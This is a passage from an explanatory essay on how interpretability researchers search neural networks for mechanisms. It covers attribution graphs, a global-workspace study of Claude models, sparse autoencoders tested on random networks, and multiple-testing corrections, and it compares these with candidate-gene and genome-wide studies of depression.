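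With so many combinations, some are likely to score well by chance, so the follow-up tests matter more than the original score. The structure held up when the researcher tested it on a separate set of cells from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human cells, and then, without refitting the heads, on immune cells from an independent group of donors.

The researcher then extracted the heads' weights and used them as a standalone method. In the researcher's own benchmarks, this method was better than the established tools at ordering cells by developmental stage, but its results at classifying them were mixed. The search had started from a claim about some unspecified part of the network, and a scan of all 96 heads narrowed it to head 5 in layer 2, which could do almost as well alone as the original three.

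The benchmark is weaker evidence about how scGPT works. The extracted method includes a small adaptor, trained afterwards, that translates the head's output into the coordinates of the structure. Good performance shows that the head contains information about cell development, but showing that scGPT uses this geometry for its own predictions would require an intervention inside the model.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

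A researcher can also assume something about a network's building blocks and leave the mechanisms open. Sparse autoencoders do this with the superposition hypothesis. In its standard form, a sparse autoencoder first converts an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths:

a = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ + c, where each f is the direction of one feature and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

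‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + … + aₘ)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

This provides a list of features at one point in the network but not the steps that connect them. A related model, a transcoder, takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output through sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers.

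Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace connections between these features and demonstrated it on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features.

The researchers first replace the model's MLP neurons with the transcoder's features, which gives a "replacement model". For each prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With the attention patterns fixed, earlier features affect later ones roughly additively, so the researchers can calculate how much each one contributed. They use these contributions to build an attribution graph, with features as nodes and their effects on one another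 as edges. They then remove the nodes and edges that contribute little and manually group features with similar meanings.

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. A shortcut that skips Texas also contributed.

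Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects. Their method of intervening guaranteed some of the agreement between the graph and the results, so they rely most on changes in the model's final output.

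The method can also produce results its users did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Intervening on these features at the line break changed the final word, while intervening on them at other positions had no effect.

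Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely. The cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is a rough success rate for the method on prompts that interested its developers, not the share of the model's behavior that sparse features explain. The failures are also hard to count as evidence against the underlying hypothesis, because the transcoder may have missed the relevant features, or the graph may have been too complicated for people to interpret.

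### A class borrowed from neuroscience

Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, is an account of how some information in the brain becomes conscious. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where any of these processes can read it. We can then talk about the information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

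*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for a similar workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. It uses global workspace theory as a list of properties to test, and takes no position on whether the models have experiences. The model should be able to report the representations in its workspace, call them up on instruction, and use them as intermediate steps in reasoning and in many different tasks. The workspace should also be selective, with routine processing happening outside it.

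They used reportability as the signature, and then tested whether the representations it picked out had the other properties. For each layer ℓ they calculated the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream in the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t affects h_final,t′, and E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying the averaged derivative by the matrix that produces the logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction represents a disposition to say its token at some point, whether or not the model is about to say it. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the set of activations formed by combining a small number of these directions, typically up to 25.

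The J-lens directions are built from effects on the output, so it isn't surprising that altering them changes what the model reports. Other results are more informative. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

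They also tested whether any representation of the same concept would have the same effect as the one in the J-space. They estimated directions for the unspoken intermediate concepts without using the J-lens, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

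To test selectivity, they gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. This seems to be strong evidence for two routes, because continuing the passage requires information about its language, just as answering the questions does.

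The evidence for use in many tasks is weaker. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 questions, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the J-lens directions for number words don't match the representations the model uses.

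### Structural signs of a workspace

The theory also suggested what the workspace should look like from the inside. Gurnee and colleagues looked for three structural signs:

| Sign | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A limited range of layers | Where J-lens readings are meaningful and persist from token to token | From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model |
| Limited capacity | How many J-lens directions are active at once, and how much of the activation they explain | Typically about 25, explaining at most 10% of the variance |
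| Broadcasting | How strongly the next MLP layer responds to J-lens directions, compared with random ones | Up to about 10 times as strongly |

They also found a small group of attention heads that seem to carry J-space content between positions. When they implanted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything, it reported the concept in 54% of trials. Ablating these heads reduced the rate to 9%, while ablating random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it.

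Anthropic invited comments on the study from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped to develop the theory's neuronal version. In that version, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing jump in activity. In their *External commentary* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues objected that the draft they had read didn't show ignition. They proposed giving the model stimuli of graded strength to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond gradually.

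Gurnee and colleagues then added a similar experiment. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about the layer where the workspace seemed to begin, the activations stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The main measurement didn't use the J-lens, so it gives independent support for that boundary. The theory predicted the sharp switch before the researchers looked for it, so this is some of the study's best evidence that a broad hypothesis can guide a search.

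Other parts of the theory have no clear match. The brain's workspace depends on recurrent loops, and a transformer has none within a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found no evidence that processing outside the J-space is split into separate modules. They don't claim to have found the full architecture of the brain's workspace, so neither gap refutes their hypothesis. But this also means the analogy gave the hypothesis fewer chances to fail than a long list of borrowed predictions might suggest.

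Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights. The original work covers only Claude models, and mostly one of them, so it is still unclear how common such a workspace is.

### What each search could not have found

When researchers choose what to score, they also make a claim about where the mechanism is and how it will appear. Each of the five searches therefore has blind spots:

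| Search | What it assumes | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | A single head does the work, and does it on random tokens | Heads that match only by meaning, and work shared between heads |
| Universal neurons | Shared mechanisms line up with single neurons | Features spread across many neurons, and mechanisms unique to one training run |
| scGPT | The structure is in the attention heads and reflects biology that someone thought to test | Structure in the MLP layers, and processes that biologists haven't described |
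| Attribution graphs | MLP layers compute with sparse features | Why heads attend where they do, and anything left in the error terms |
| Global workspace | Each concept in the workspace corresponds to a single token | Concepts without a one-token name, and the relations between concepts |

Some of these blind spots have probably already affected results. Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left the usual start-of-text token out of their copying test, and found that without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text score unusually low on the test sequences. A small detail of the input can therefore cause a screen to miss real members of the class.

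Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or their transcoder may lack features for some of the words. This search can't distinguish the two explanations, because it finds only plans that have a transcoder feature. A circular feature like the one for weekdays would cause a similar problem, since the transcoder would probably split it into several directions.

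Repeating a measurement with different units can reveal such gaps. Gurnee and colleagues did this by measuring how strongly MLP layers respond to features from a sparse autoencoder. The MLPs in the first layers of the workspace responded more strongly to the features most closely aligned with the J-space than to the J-lens directions themselves. They took this as evidence that the J-lens captures the workspace only partially, perhaps because it is limited to single-token descriptions.

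The J-lens is also weakest in the first third of the model, where its readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing that the model could report or whether they contain something reportable that the lens can't read. The blending experiment suggests that the boundary is real, but it doesn't rule out an earlier part of the workspace that has a different form.

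### The case for observation before theory

Another response to these problems is to start with less theory. The forum essay *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* proposes "prosaic interpretability", which builds up ideas from empirical observation without relying strongly on an existing theory of neural networks. The essay follows six months of work on mechanistic interpretability, including work with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and concludes that models are messy in ways that current theories can't simply explain.

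The essay's main complaint is that researchers focus too much on validating a framework, such as sparse autoencoders or the linear representation hypothesis, and too little on the question they wanted to answer. The author had looked for circuits that make a small model, Gemma 2B, refuse requests, and largely found nothing interesting. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, the version before it learned to act as an assistant, didn't help. The author reports that others later confirmed that these autoencoders don't capture the direction that controls refusal, which makes this a good example of a search that fails because of its units, in this case the autoencoders' features.

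The essay's example of the alternative is Owain Evans's research on questions such as whether a model that learns "A is B" can also infer "B is A". It compares this approach to inoculation, which people practised long before the germ theory of disease. Testing what works can produce useful results before anyone fully understands the mechanism.

One commenter objected that the papers the essay praises are hardly about a model's internals. Most establish general facts about how inputs relate to outputs, and a few speculate about the structure behind those facts. The author accepted much of this and said that the real goal is to understand what a model does, and that understanding its components is only a means to that goal. Prosaic interpretability is then more an argument for working on different questions than a rival way of searching for mechanisms.

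The author also conceded that this kind of research needs theory. In a reply, they wrote that Evans's group uses a collection of rough models, probably somewhat wrong but still useful, to decide which experiments to try. Researchers seldom write these models down because they are harder to defend than the results. On this account, broad hypotheses do guide the approach, but readers can't easily see them or check whether they failed.

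The essay's worry about frameworks seems reasonable, particularly when a method gives the same kind of answer whatever the network contains. But a broad hypothesis can leave plenty of room for observation. Lindsey and colleagues were wrong about how the model writes couplets, and they could discover this because their method required sparse features to exist but didn't specify what they would represent or when they would be active.

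## What must a search through thousands of components do to exclude chance findings?

Any component can pass a screen by luck. A component's p-value is the probability that one without the property researchers are looking for would score at least as high. If they keep every component with a p-value below 0.05, each component without the property has a 5% chance of passing. A screen of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small would then yield about 7 false hits if no head had the property (144 × 0.05 = 7.2), and a screen of the model's 32,491 connections would yield about 1,625 if no connection had it.

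### Limiting the false hits

These false hits make up a larger share of the results when real ones are rare. Suppose 26 of the 144 heads have the property and the test detects 80% of them. The screen will find about 21 real members and 6 false ones, so roughly a fifth of its hits are wrong. If only two heads have the property, the same screen will find one or two real members and about 7 false ones, so about four fifths of its hits are wrong.

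The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so the threshold becomes 0.05/144 (about 0.00035) for each head and 0.05/32,491 (about 0.0000015) for each connection. This keeps the probability of any false hit in the whole screen at 5% or less, but the screen misses more of the real members.

A milder alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false hits among the components that pass. In the usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

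p₍k₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

and keeps the first k components. If ten heads in GPT-2 small have p-values of 0.003, all ten pass, although none of them would pass under Bonferroni. A search that keeps 1,000 connections may include about 50 false ones. That is acceptable to someone who wants candidates for further experiments, but not to someone who wants to claim a role for one particular connection.

Both methods are harder to use when the tests depend on one another, as they do in a neural network. Some heads take other heads' output as input, some do nearly the same job, and researchers usually score them all on the same prompts. An unusual batch of prompts can therefore raise many scores together. The average number of false hits is still about 7, but any one screen might have none or as many as 40.

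Bonferroni's guarantee holds under any dependence, but its threshold can be much too strict. If the 144 heads behaved like 20 independent groups, a threshold of about 0.0025 would be enough, but nobody knows the right number of groups. Geneticists have the same problem with neighbouring variants and settled on a single threshold for the whole genome. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version that holds under any dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.6 for 144 heads and 11 for 32,491 connections.

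Some signatures are so distinctive that correcting for the number of components searched matters little. On a repeated sequence of 100 random tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly would score at most 0.01 for prefix matching, so no reasonable correction would remove the high-scoring heads that Olsson and colleagues found. Chance findings are more likely when the signature is a weak correlation or a small change in the output.

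### The strongest hit looks too strong

If 144 independent heads all have no effect, the largest measured effect will still average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Even when a component that passes the screen has a real effect, the measured effect will usually be too large, because components are more likely to pass when noise inflates their measurements.

Suppose a head's true contribution to the logit difference is 0.30, measured with a standard error of 0.10. Its measured effect must reach about 0.36 to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens in about 28% of screens, and the measured effect in those screens averages 0.42, which is 40% too high. A stricter threshold prevents more false hits but increases this overestimate, because the head then needs a larger upward error to pass.

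To avoid overestimating the effect of a head that passed the search's threshold, researchers should measure the effect again on new prompts and report the second figure. The second measurement doesn't determine whether the head is included, so it is as likely to be too low as too high.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its examples include feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and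 causal abstraction.

The paper's simplest example uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with all its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations in each layer, and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Several directions in the activations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers left out any correction to show what an uncorrected analysis returns, and they don't expect these weak correlations to remain significant after correction.

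A correction doesn't help when the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. To deal with these cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network. If T is the score that measures how well the explanation fits, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

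With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is low enough to test one claim at the 5% level, but not to screen a network's components with a Bonferroni correction. To reach the corrected threshold, a screen of 144 heads would need 2,879 random networks, and a screen of 32,491 connections would need about 650,000.

In such cases, statisticians can reduce the computation by comparing the highest score in the trained network with the highest score in each random one. The whole screen then counts as one test, so 19 random networks are enough. The comparison also accounts for some of the dependence between heads, since the heads of a random network depend on one another too.

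The paper applies its test to three sets of probes, with 100 random networks each:

- Probes for sentiment in BERT beat random guessing at every layer by a wide margin. None of the layers was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers randomised Pythia-160m's layers but kept its trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone already explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly, and the last of them clearly beat the random baseline.

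Even a random network gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. The comparison shows how much the trained network adds to what a probe could already get from the words. This experiment detected no addition for sentiment, but BERT may still represent sentiment.

A baseline that randomises only the layers, as in the third experiment, shows whether the information was already in the embeddings. Comparison with a partly trained network can show whether a structure appeared early or late in training, and training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it does when there is nothing to learn.

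*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a test against random networks "a low bar", because it can't show which of several explanations of a trained network is right. More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they measure error. They should then report their uncertainty and, if several explanations fit equally well, report all of them.

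Some incorrect circuits match a network's output on every input and can be ruled out only by changing components directly. Suppose two components, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output for both inputs, and so does a circuit with only B. But if we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the real output becomes 1, while the circuit with only B still gives 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both.

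### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

The superposition hypothesis predicts that a sparse autoencoder will find many interpretable directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether finding them depends on the model having been trained. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions used the weights from before training began. Others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the original embeddings. In a separate control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a stable meaning.

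The language model Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, basing each explanation on texts that activated the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones on which the feature was active.

In many settings, explanations of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models and narrower in the largest. This may explain why an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, which used a one-layer transformer, did find a difference in such scores between trained and random networks.

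Most features in the random networks were active on only one token or a few. One feature from an untrained network was active on "trainers", whether the word referred to tennis coaches, training simulators or running shoes. A feature like this is easy to explain accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones, and only the trained models had features that were both widely spread and well explained.

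One reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that several interpretability researchers considered the finding valid but thought that the automatic explanation method accounted for part of it. Heap and colleagues limit their claim to the scores and don't argue that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They tested only the Pythia family. Their result seems to show that a high average score isn't evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

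*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used a trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, stayed fixed at random values. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The main experiments used a layer of Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders with 73,728 features.

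In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts such as the country a city is in. But the closest matches on these measures came from the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees and so had a lot of room to learn. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Fully trained autoencoders therefore do better than fully random directions, though by less than many people would have expected.

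The paper also measured how well the single best feature could identify a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. With fixed random directions, accuracy reached 0.70, the same as for the ordinary autoencoder in that setting, while random guessing would give 0.50. Because of multiple testing, some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by chance, so a fair test compares the best of them with the best of 73,728 random features.

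Neither study tested transcoders, the related models used to build the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the same baselines would work for transcoders but doesn't claim that the results would be the same.

### Checking the results as they arrive

Researchers usually check the results as they add prompts, continuing if the answer is unclear and stopping when it looks good, instead of fixing the number of prompts in advance. Each check is another chance of a false positive, so stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gives a false positive rate above 5%, even with only one hypothesis.

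Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a remedy from statistics called a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval Cₙ after every observation n, such that

P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the true average score and δ is the permitted error rate. Since there is a 95% chance that all the intervals are right (for δ = 0.05), the researcher can look as often as they like and stop whenever they want. Methods with this property are called anytime-valid.

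The simplest version divides δ among the looks. The n-th look gets an error rate of 6δ/(π²n²), and these rates add up to at most δ however long the experiment continues. For scores between 0 and 1, the estimate after 2,000 observations is accurate to within about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for an ordinary interval of the same type.

A second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible value m of the true average. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will differ from m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher therefore rules out m once the gambler reaches 20.

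Asiaee used this method on five circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, each with 3 to 13 heads. The test ran the model on an altered sentence, restored the circuit's activations from the original sentence and measured what fraction of the logit difference returned. The average fraction for each circuit was between 0.959 and 0.972. The betting method needed 102 observations to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the difference, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

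A circuit of only three name movers also passed the 90% mark, after 110 observations. The method can therefore show that a score is reliable, but not whether the circuit is complete. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a quantity accurately from choosing a quantity that captures the mechanism. That choice also includes how severe the intervention is. In a small digit-recognition network, one simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when the test swapped about a tenth of the simplified version's units, but only 69% of the time when it swapped half.

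These guarantees cover repeated looks at one claim fixed in advance. The researcher can also direct more tests at likely failures, if they weight the results to correct for this. But a revised hypothesis is a new claim. For a search through K candidates, Asiaee suggests dividing δ by K, dropping poor candidates early, or using an anytime-valid form of false discovery rate control.

If the number of revisions is unknown, a researcher can allow an error rate of 0.025 for the first hypothesis and halve it for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 0.05. But each revised hypothesis needs new data, because the old data suggested the revision.

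### Screens that nobody declares

A specific circuit hypothesis avoids these problems only if the researcher had no other candidates, so that there was just one claim and one test. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three attention heads, so a claim about three named heads may have been picked out by a long search.

If each wrong circuit has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, a researcher who tries 14 wrong circuits is more likely than not to see at least one pass. Of 200 wrong circuits, about 10 will pass. A paper that reports one of these without mentioning the other 199 tests presents the result of a screen as a single test, and readers can't correct for the tests they don't know about.

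A researcher may do this without being dishonest, by dropping most of the candidates after a quick look and not thinking of them as tests. Changing the method has the same effect as changing the circuit, and Mahale's grid of settings would have given an analyst thousands of passing circuits to choose from.

AI agents could make such searches much larger. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a system in which an expert, such as a doctor, questions a model's answer. An agent would turn the expert's correction into a hypothesis about the model's internal components, look for the features, neurons or circuits responsible, and try several ways of editing them in parallel. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet. If the system works, an agent could test hundreds of named circuits before a person sees any of them.

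Software can record every test an agent runs, so a reader with the complete log knows how many tests to correct for. People's memories of what they tried are less reliable, so an accurate count may be easier to get from an automated search than from a researcher working by hand.

### New data and advance plans

Held-out confirmation is the simplest protection against chance findings when nobody knows how many hypotheses the researcher has tried. The researcher sets some data aside, searches freely in the rest, and then tests the chosen claim once on the held-out data. The number of earlier attempts doesn't affect this test, because none of them used that data.

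Testing only the candidates on new prompts also makes the correction less severe. If a screen of 144 heads produces ten candidates, the second stage involves only ten tests, so its Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 instead of 0.00035. New prompts are very easy to produce for many language tasks, so researchers have little excuse for confirming a circuit on the same prompts they used to find it.

A screen needs both held-out data and a random network as a null baseline. Held-out data protects against lucky samples, but it wouldn't exclude the feature for "trainers", which would respond to the same word in any new text even though its network has learned nothing. Running the method on a random network shows what it finds without any training.

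Pre-registration protects against changes in the analysis by having researchers publish, before the test, the components they will score, the signature, the threshold, the baseline and the data for confirmation. Psychology adopted the practice after many of its published findings failed to replicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it for interpretability, but exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. The exemption seems right, since Wang and colleagues could hardly have registered a test for backup name movers before they knew such heads existed, though they could have registered one afterwards for a new set of prompts.

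A plan written in advance is less convincing when many people have already studied the model, as with GPT-2 small. Training a new network from a different random seed avoids this problem because nobody has looked inside it. But head 5.5 in the new network has no particular relation to head 5.5 in the original, so researchers can use the new network to test whether induction heads form again, but not whether heads 5.5 and 6.9 of GPT-2 small are induction heads.

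## What did large-scale screens do for biology that specific guesses did not?

Until the early 2000s, reading even one stretch of DNA in a few hundred people was slow and expensive, so geneticists who studied common diseases had to begin with guesses about specific genes. In a candidate gene study, researchers choose a few genes in advance, usually because of what those genes' proteins do, and test whether people with a trait carry different versions from people without it. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) makes the same comparison for variants, or places where people's DNA differs, across the whole genome. It starts from the much broader hypothesis that common variants somewhere in the genome affect the trait.

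Depression is a good case for comparing the two approaches. Researchers spent about 25 years studying candidate genes for it, and a later team checked the results in samples large enough for a genome-wide association study (GWAS).

### A plausible gene for depression

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression. The gene SLC6A4 was an obvious candidate because common antidepressants such as Prozac block the protein it encodes, which removes the signalling chemical serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. The gene's control region contains 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of repeated DNA that comes in a short and a long version. The difference in length is big enough for simple laboratory methods to detect, and the short version seemed to make the gene less active.

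Early studies found that 5-HTTLPR was associated with depression, but attempts to replicate them gave inconsistent results. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that, among 847 young adults in New Zealand, the link between stressful life events and depression was stronger in people with the short version of 5-HTTLPR. This could explain the inconsistency, because if the variant matters only under stress, studies that ignored stress would disagree. By 2018, other papers had cited their paper more than 8,000 times.

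Researchers tested many other genes in the same way. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) counts almost 200 and notes that few groups agreed with each other. Pooling the studies didn't settle matters. The review lists five pooled analyses of 5-HTTLPR's direct effect, of which three were statistically significant and two were not.

The samples were far too small. In a review of 103 studies of gene-environment interactions published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people. The strongest variant in a later GWAS of depression raises the odds of depression by only 4.4%, and a study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level. With 345 people, the chance would be about 6%, just above the 5% false positive rate. About a fifth of the significant results would point in the wrong direction, and all of them would overstate the effect's size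 at least sevenfold.

Selective publication probably hid the problem. In the same review, 96% of the studies that reported a new interaction found a significant result, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate one. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones.

Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019), a blog essay on this literature, concludes that a positive result for a specific depression gene is almost certainly false if the study had fewer than 34,000 people. This is slightly overstated, because a smaller study could detect a gene with a larger effect. Large GWAS had found no common variants with such effects, but they hadn't directly examined repeated stretches of DNA like 5-HTTLPR, and they mostly didn't account for stress. Supporters of the candidate genes could therefore still argue that nobody had tested their hypotheses properly.

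### Eighteen candidates in 620,000 people

Border and colleagues (2019) ran that test in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*. They found 18 genes that had appeared in at least ten studies of depression between 1991 and 2016. For 16 of these, most studies had focused on one variant. The team pre-registered its analyses and then used data on 621,214 people, 177,950 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 443,264 from an international collection of depression studies. Individual analyses used between 62,138 and 443,264 people.

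UK Biobank had not measured 5-HTTLPR, so Border and colleagues inferred each person's version from nearby variants, a method that was right at least about 92% of the time in test data. They examined eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes. They also tested whether the variants mattered more for people who had experienced childhood trauma, recent trauma or poverty.

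The team set a lenient p-value threshold of about 0.003, which corrects for testing 16 variants but not for the many ways it tested each one. Even so, only one variant passed. Each copy of one version of this variant, in the gene COMT, was associated with a 1.7% lower score for current severity. None of the interactions with trauma or poverty passed. Childhood trauma raised the odds of a lifetime diagnosis by about 66%, but this effect hardly differed between people with different versions of 5-HTTLPR (p = 0.919).

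Border and colleagues also looked at all the common variants in and around each of the 18 genes. One gene, DRD2, was clearly associated with depression in the international sample, but not in UK Biobank. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

Poor measurement can't explain why the large effects in the older depression literature disappeared in large studies, although a common objection is that these studies measure depression crudely, often with a short questionnaire. Border and colleagues ran a simulation in which a coin toss determined half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma. They found that they would still almost always detect an effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of finding.

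They also took the 16 strongest results from the international sample's GWAS and tested them in UK Biobank at the same threshold. Three passed, which is not much better than the candidate genes did, but the team had expected only two to seven to pass because these variants have such small effects. The candidate genes, by contrast, did not show the large effects that earlier studies had claimed for them.

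Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, said in CU Boulder's *Do 'depression genes' exist?* (2019) that geneticists had known for years that the candidate approach was flawed, but that researchers in other fields, including psychology, had kept using it. The genes still appear in new work, such as *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026), a review of whether exercise changes their effects. The review describes a large and reliable interaction between exercise and any single common variant as possible but statistically unlikely.

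GWAS had two advantages over the candidate studies. The first was sample size, though a candidate study of 100,000 people would also have shown that 5-HTTLPR has no large effect. The second was that they covered the whole genome, so researchers could compare the 18 chosen genes with all the rest and find associations in places that nobody had thought to test.

### An early scan that worked

Klein, Zeiss and colleagues (2005), in *Complement Factor H Polymorphism in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, reported one of the first genome-wide scans, which needed only 146 people. They compared 96 people with age-related macular degeneration and 50 without it at 116,204 genetic variants. The disease damages the centre of the retina and is a major cause of blindness in old age. One common variant, in the gene for complement factor H, was strongly associated with the disease. Complement factor H is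 a protein that restrains the complement system, which is part of the body's defence against microbes.

The p-value was below 1 in 10 million, and the threshold after correcting for 116,204 tests was about 4.3 in 10 million. People with two copies of the risk version were 7.4 times as likely to have the disease (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 19). Klein and colleagues then sequenced the gene and found a nearby variant that changes the amino acid at position 402 of the protein. That position is in a region that binds other molecules, including one involved in inflammation, so the variant could plausibly affect how the protein works.

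A scan this small succeeded only because the effect was so large. It would almost certainly have missed a variant with an effect as small as those typically linked to depression. The result was still valuable because it identified a gene where existing knowledge had not. *The Impact of the Human Genome Project on Complex Disease* (2014) points out that researchers already knew inflammation contributed to macular degeneration, but this had not led them to any confirmed gene.

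### Two specific guesses that were right

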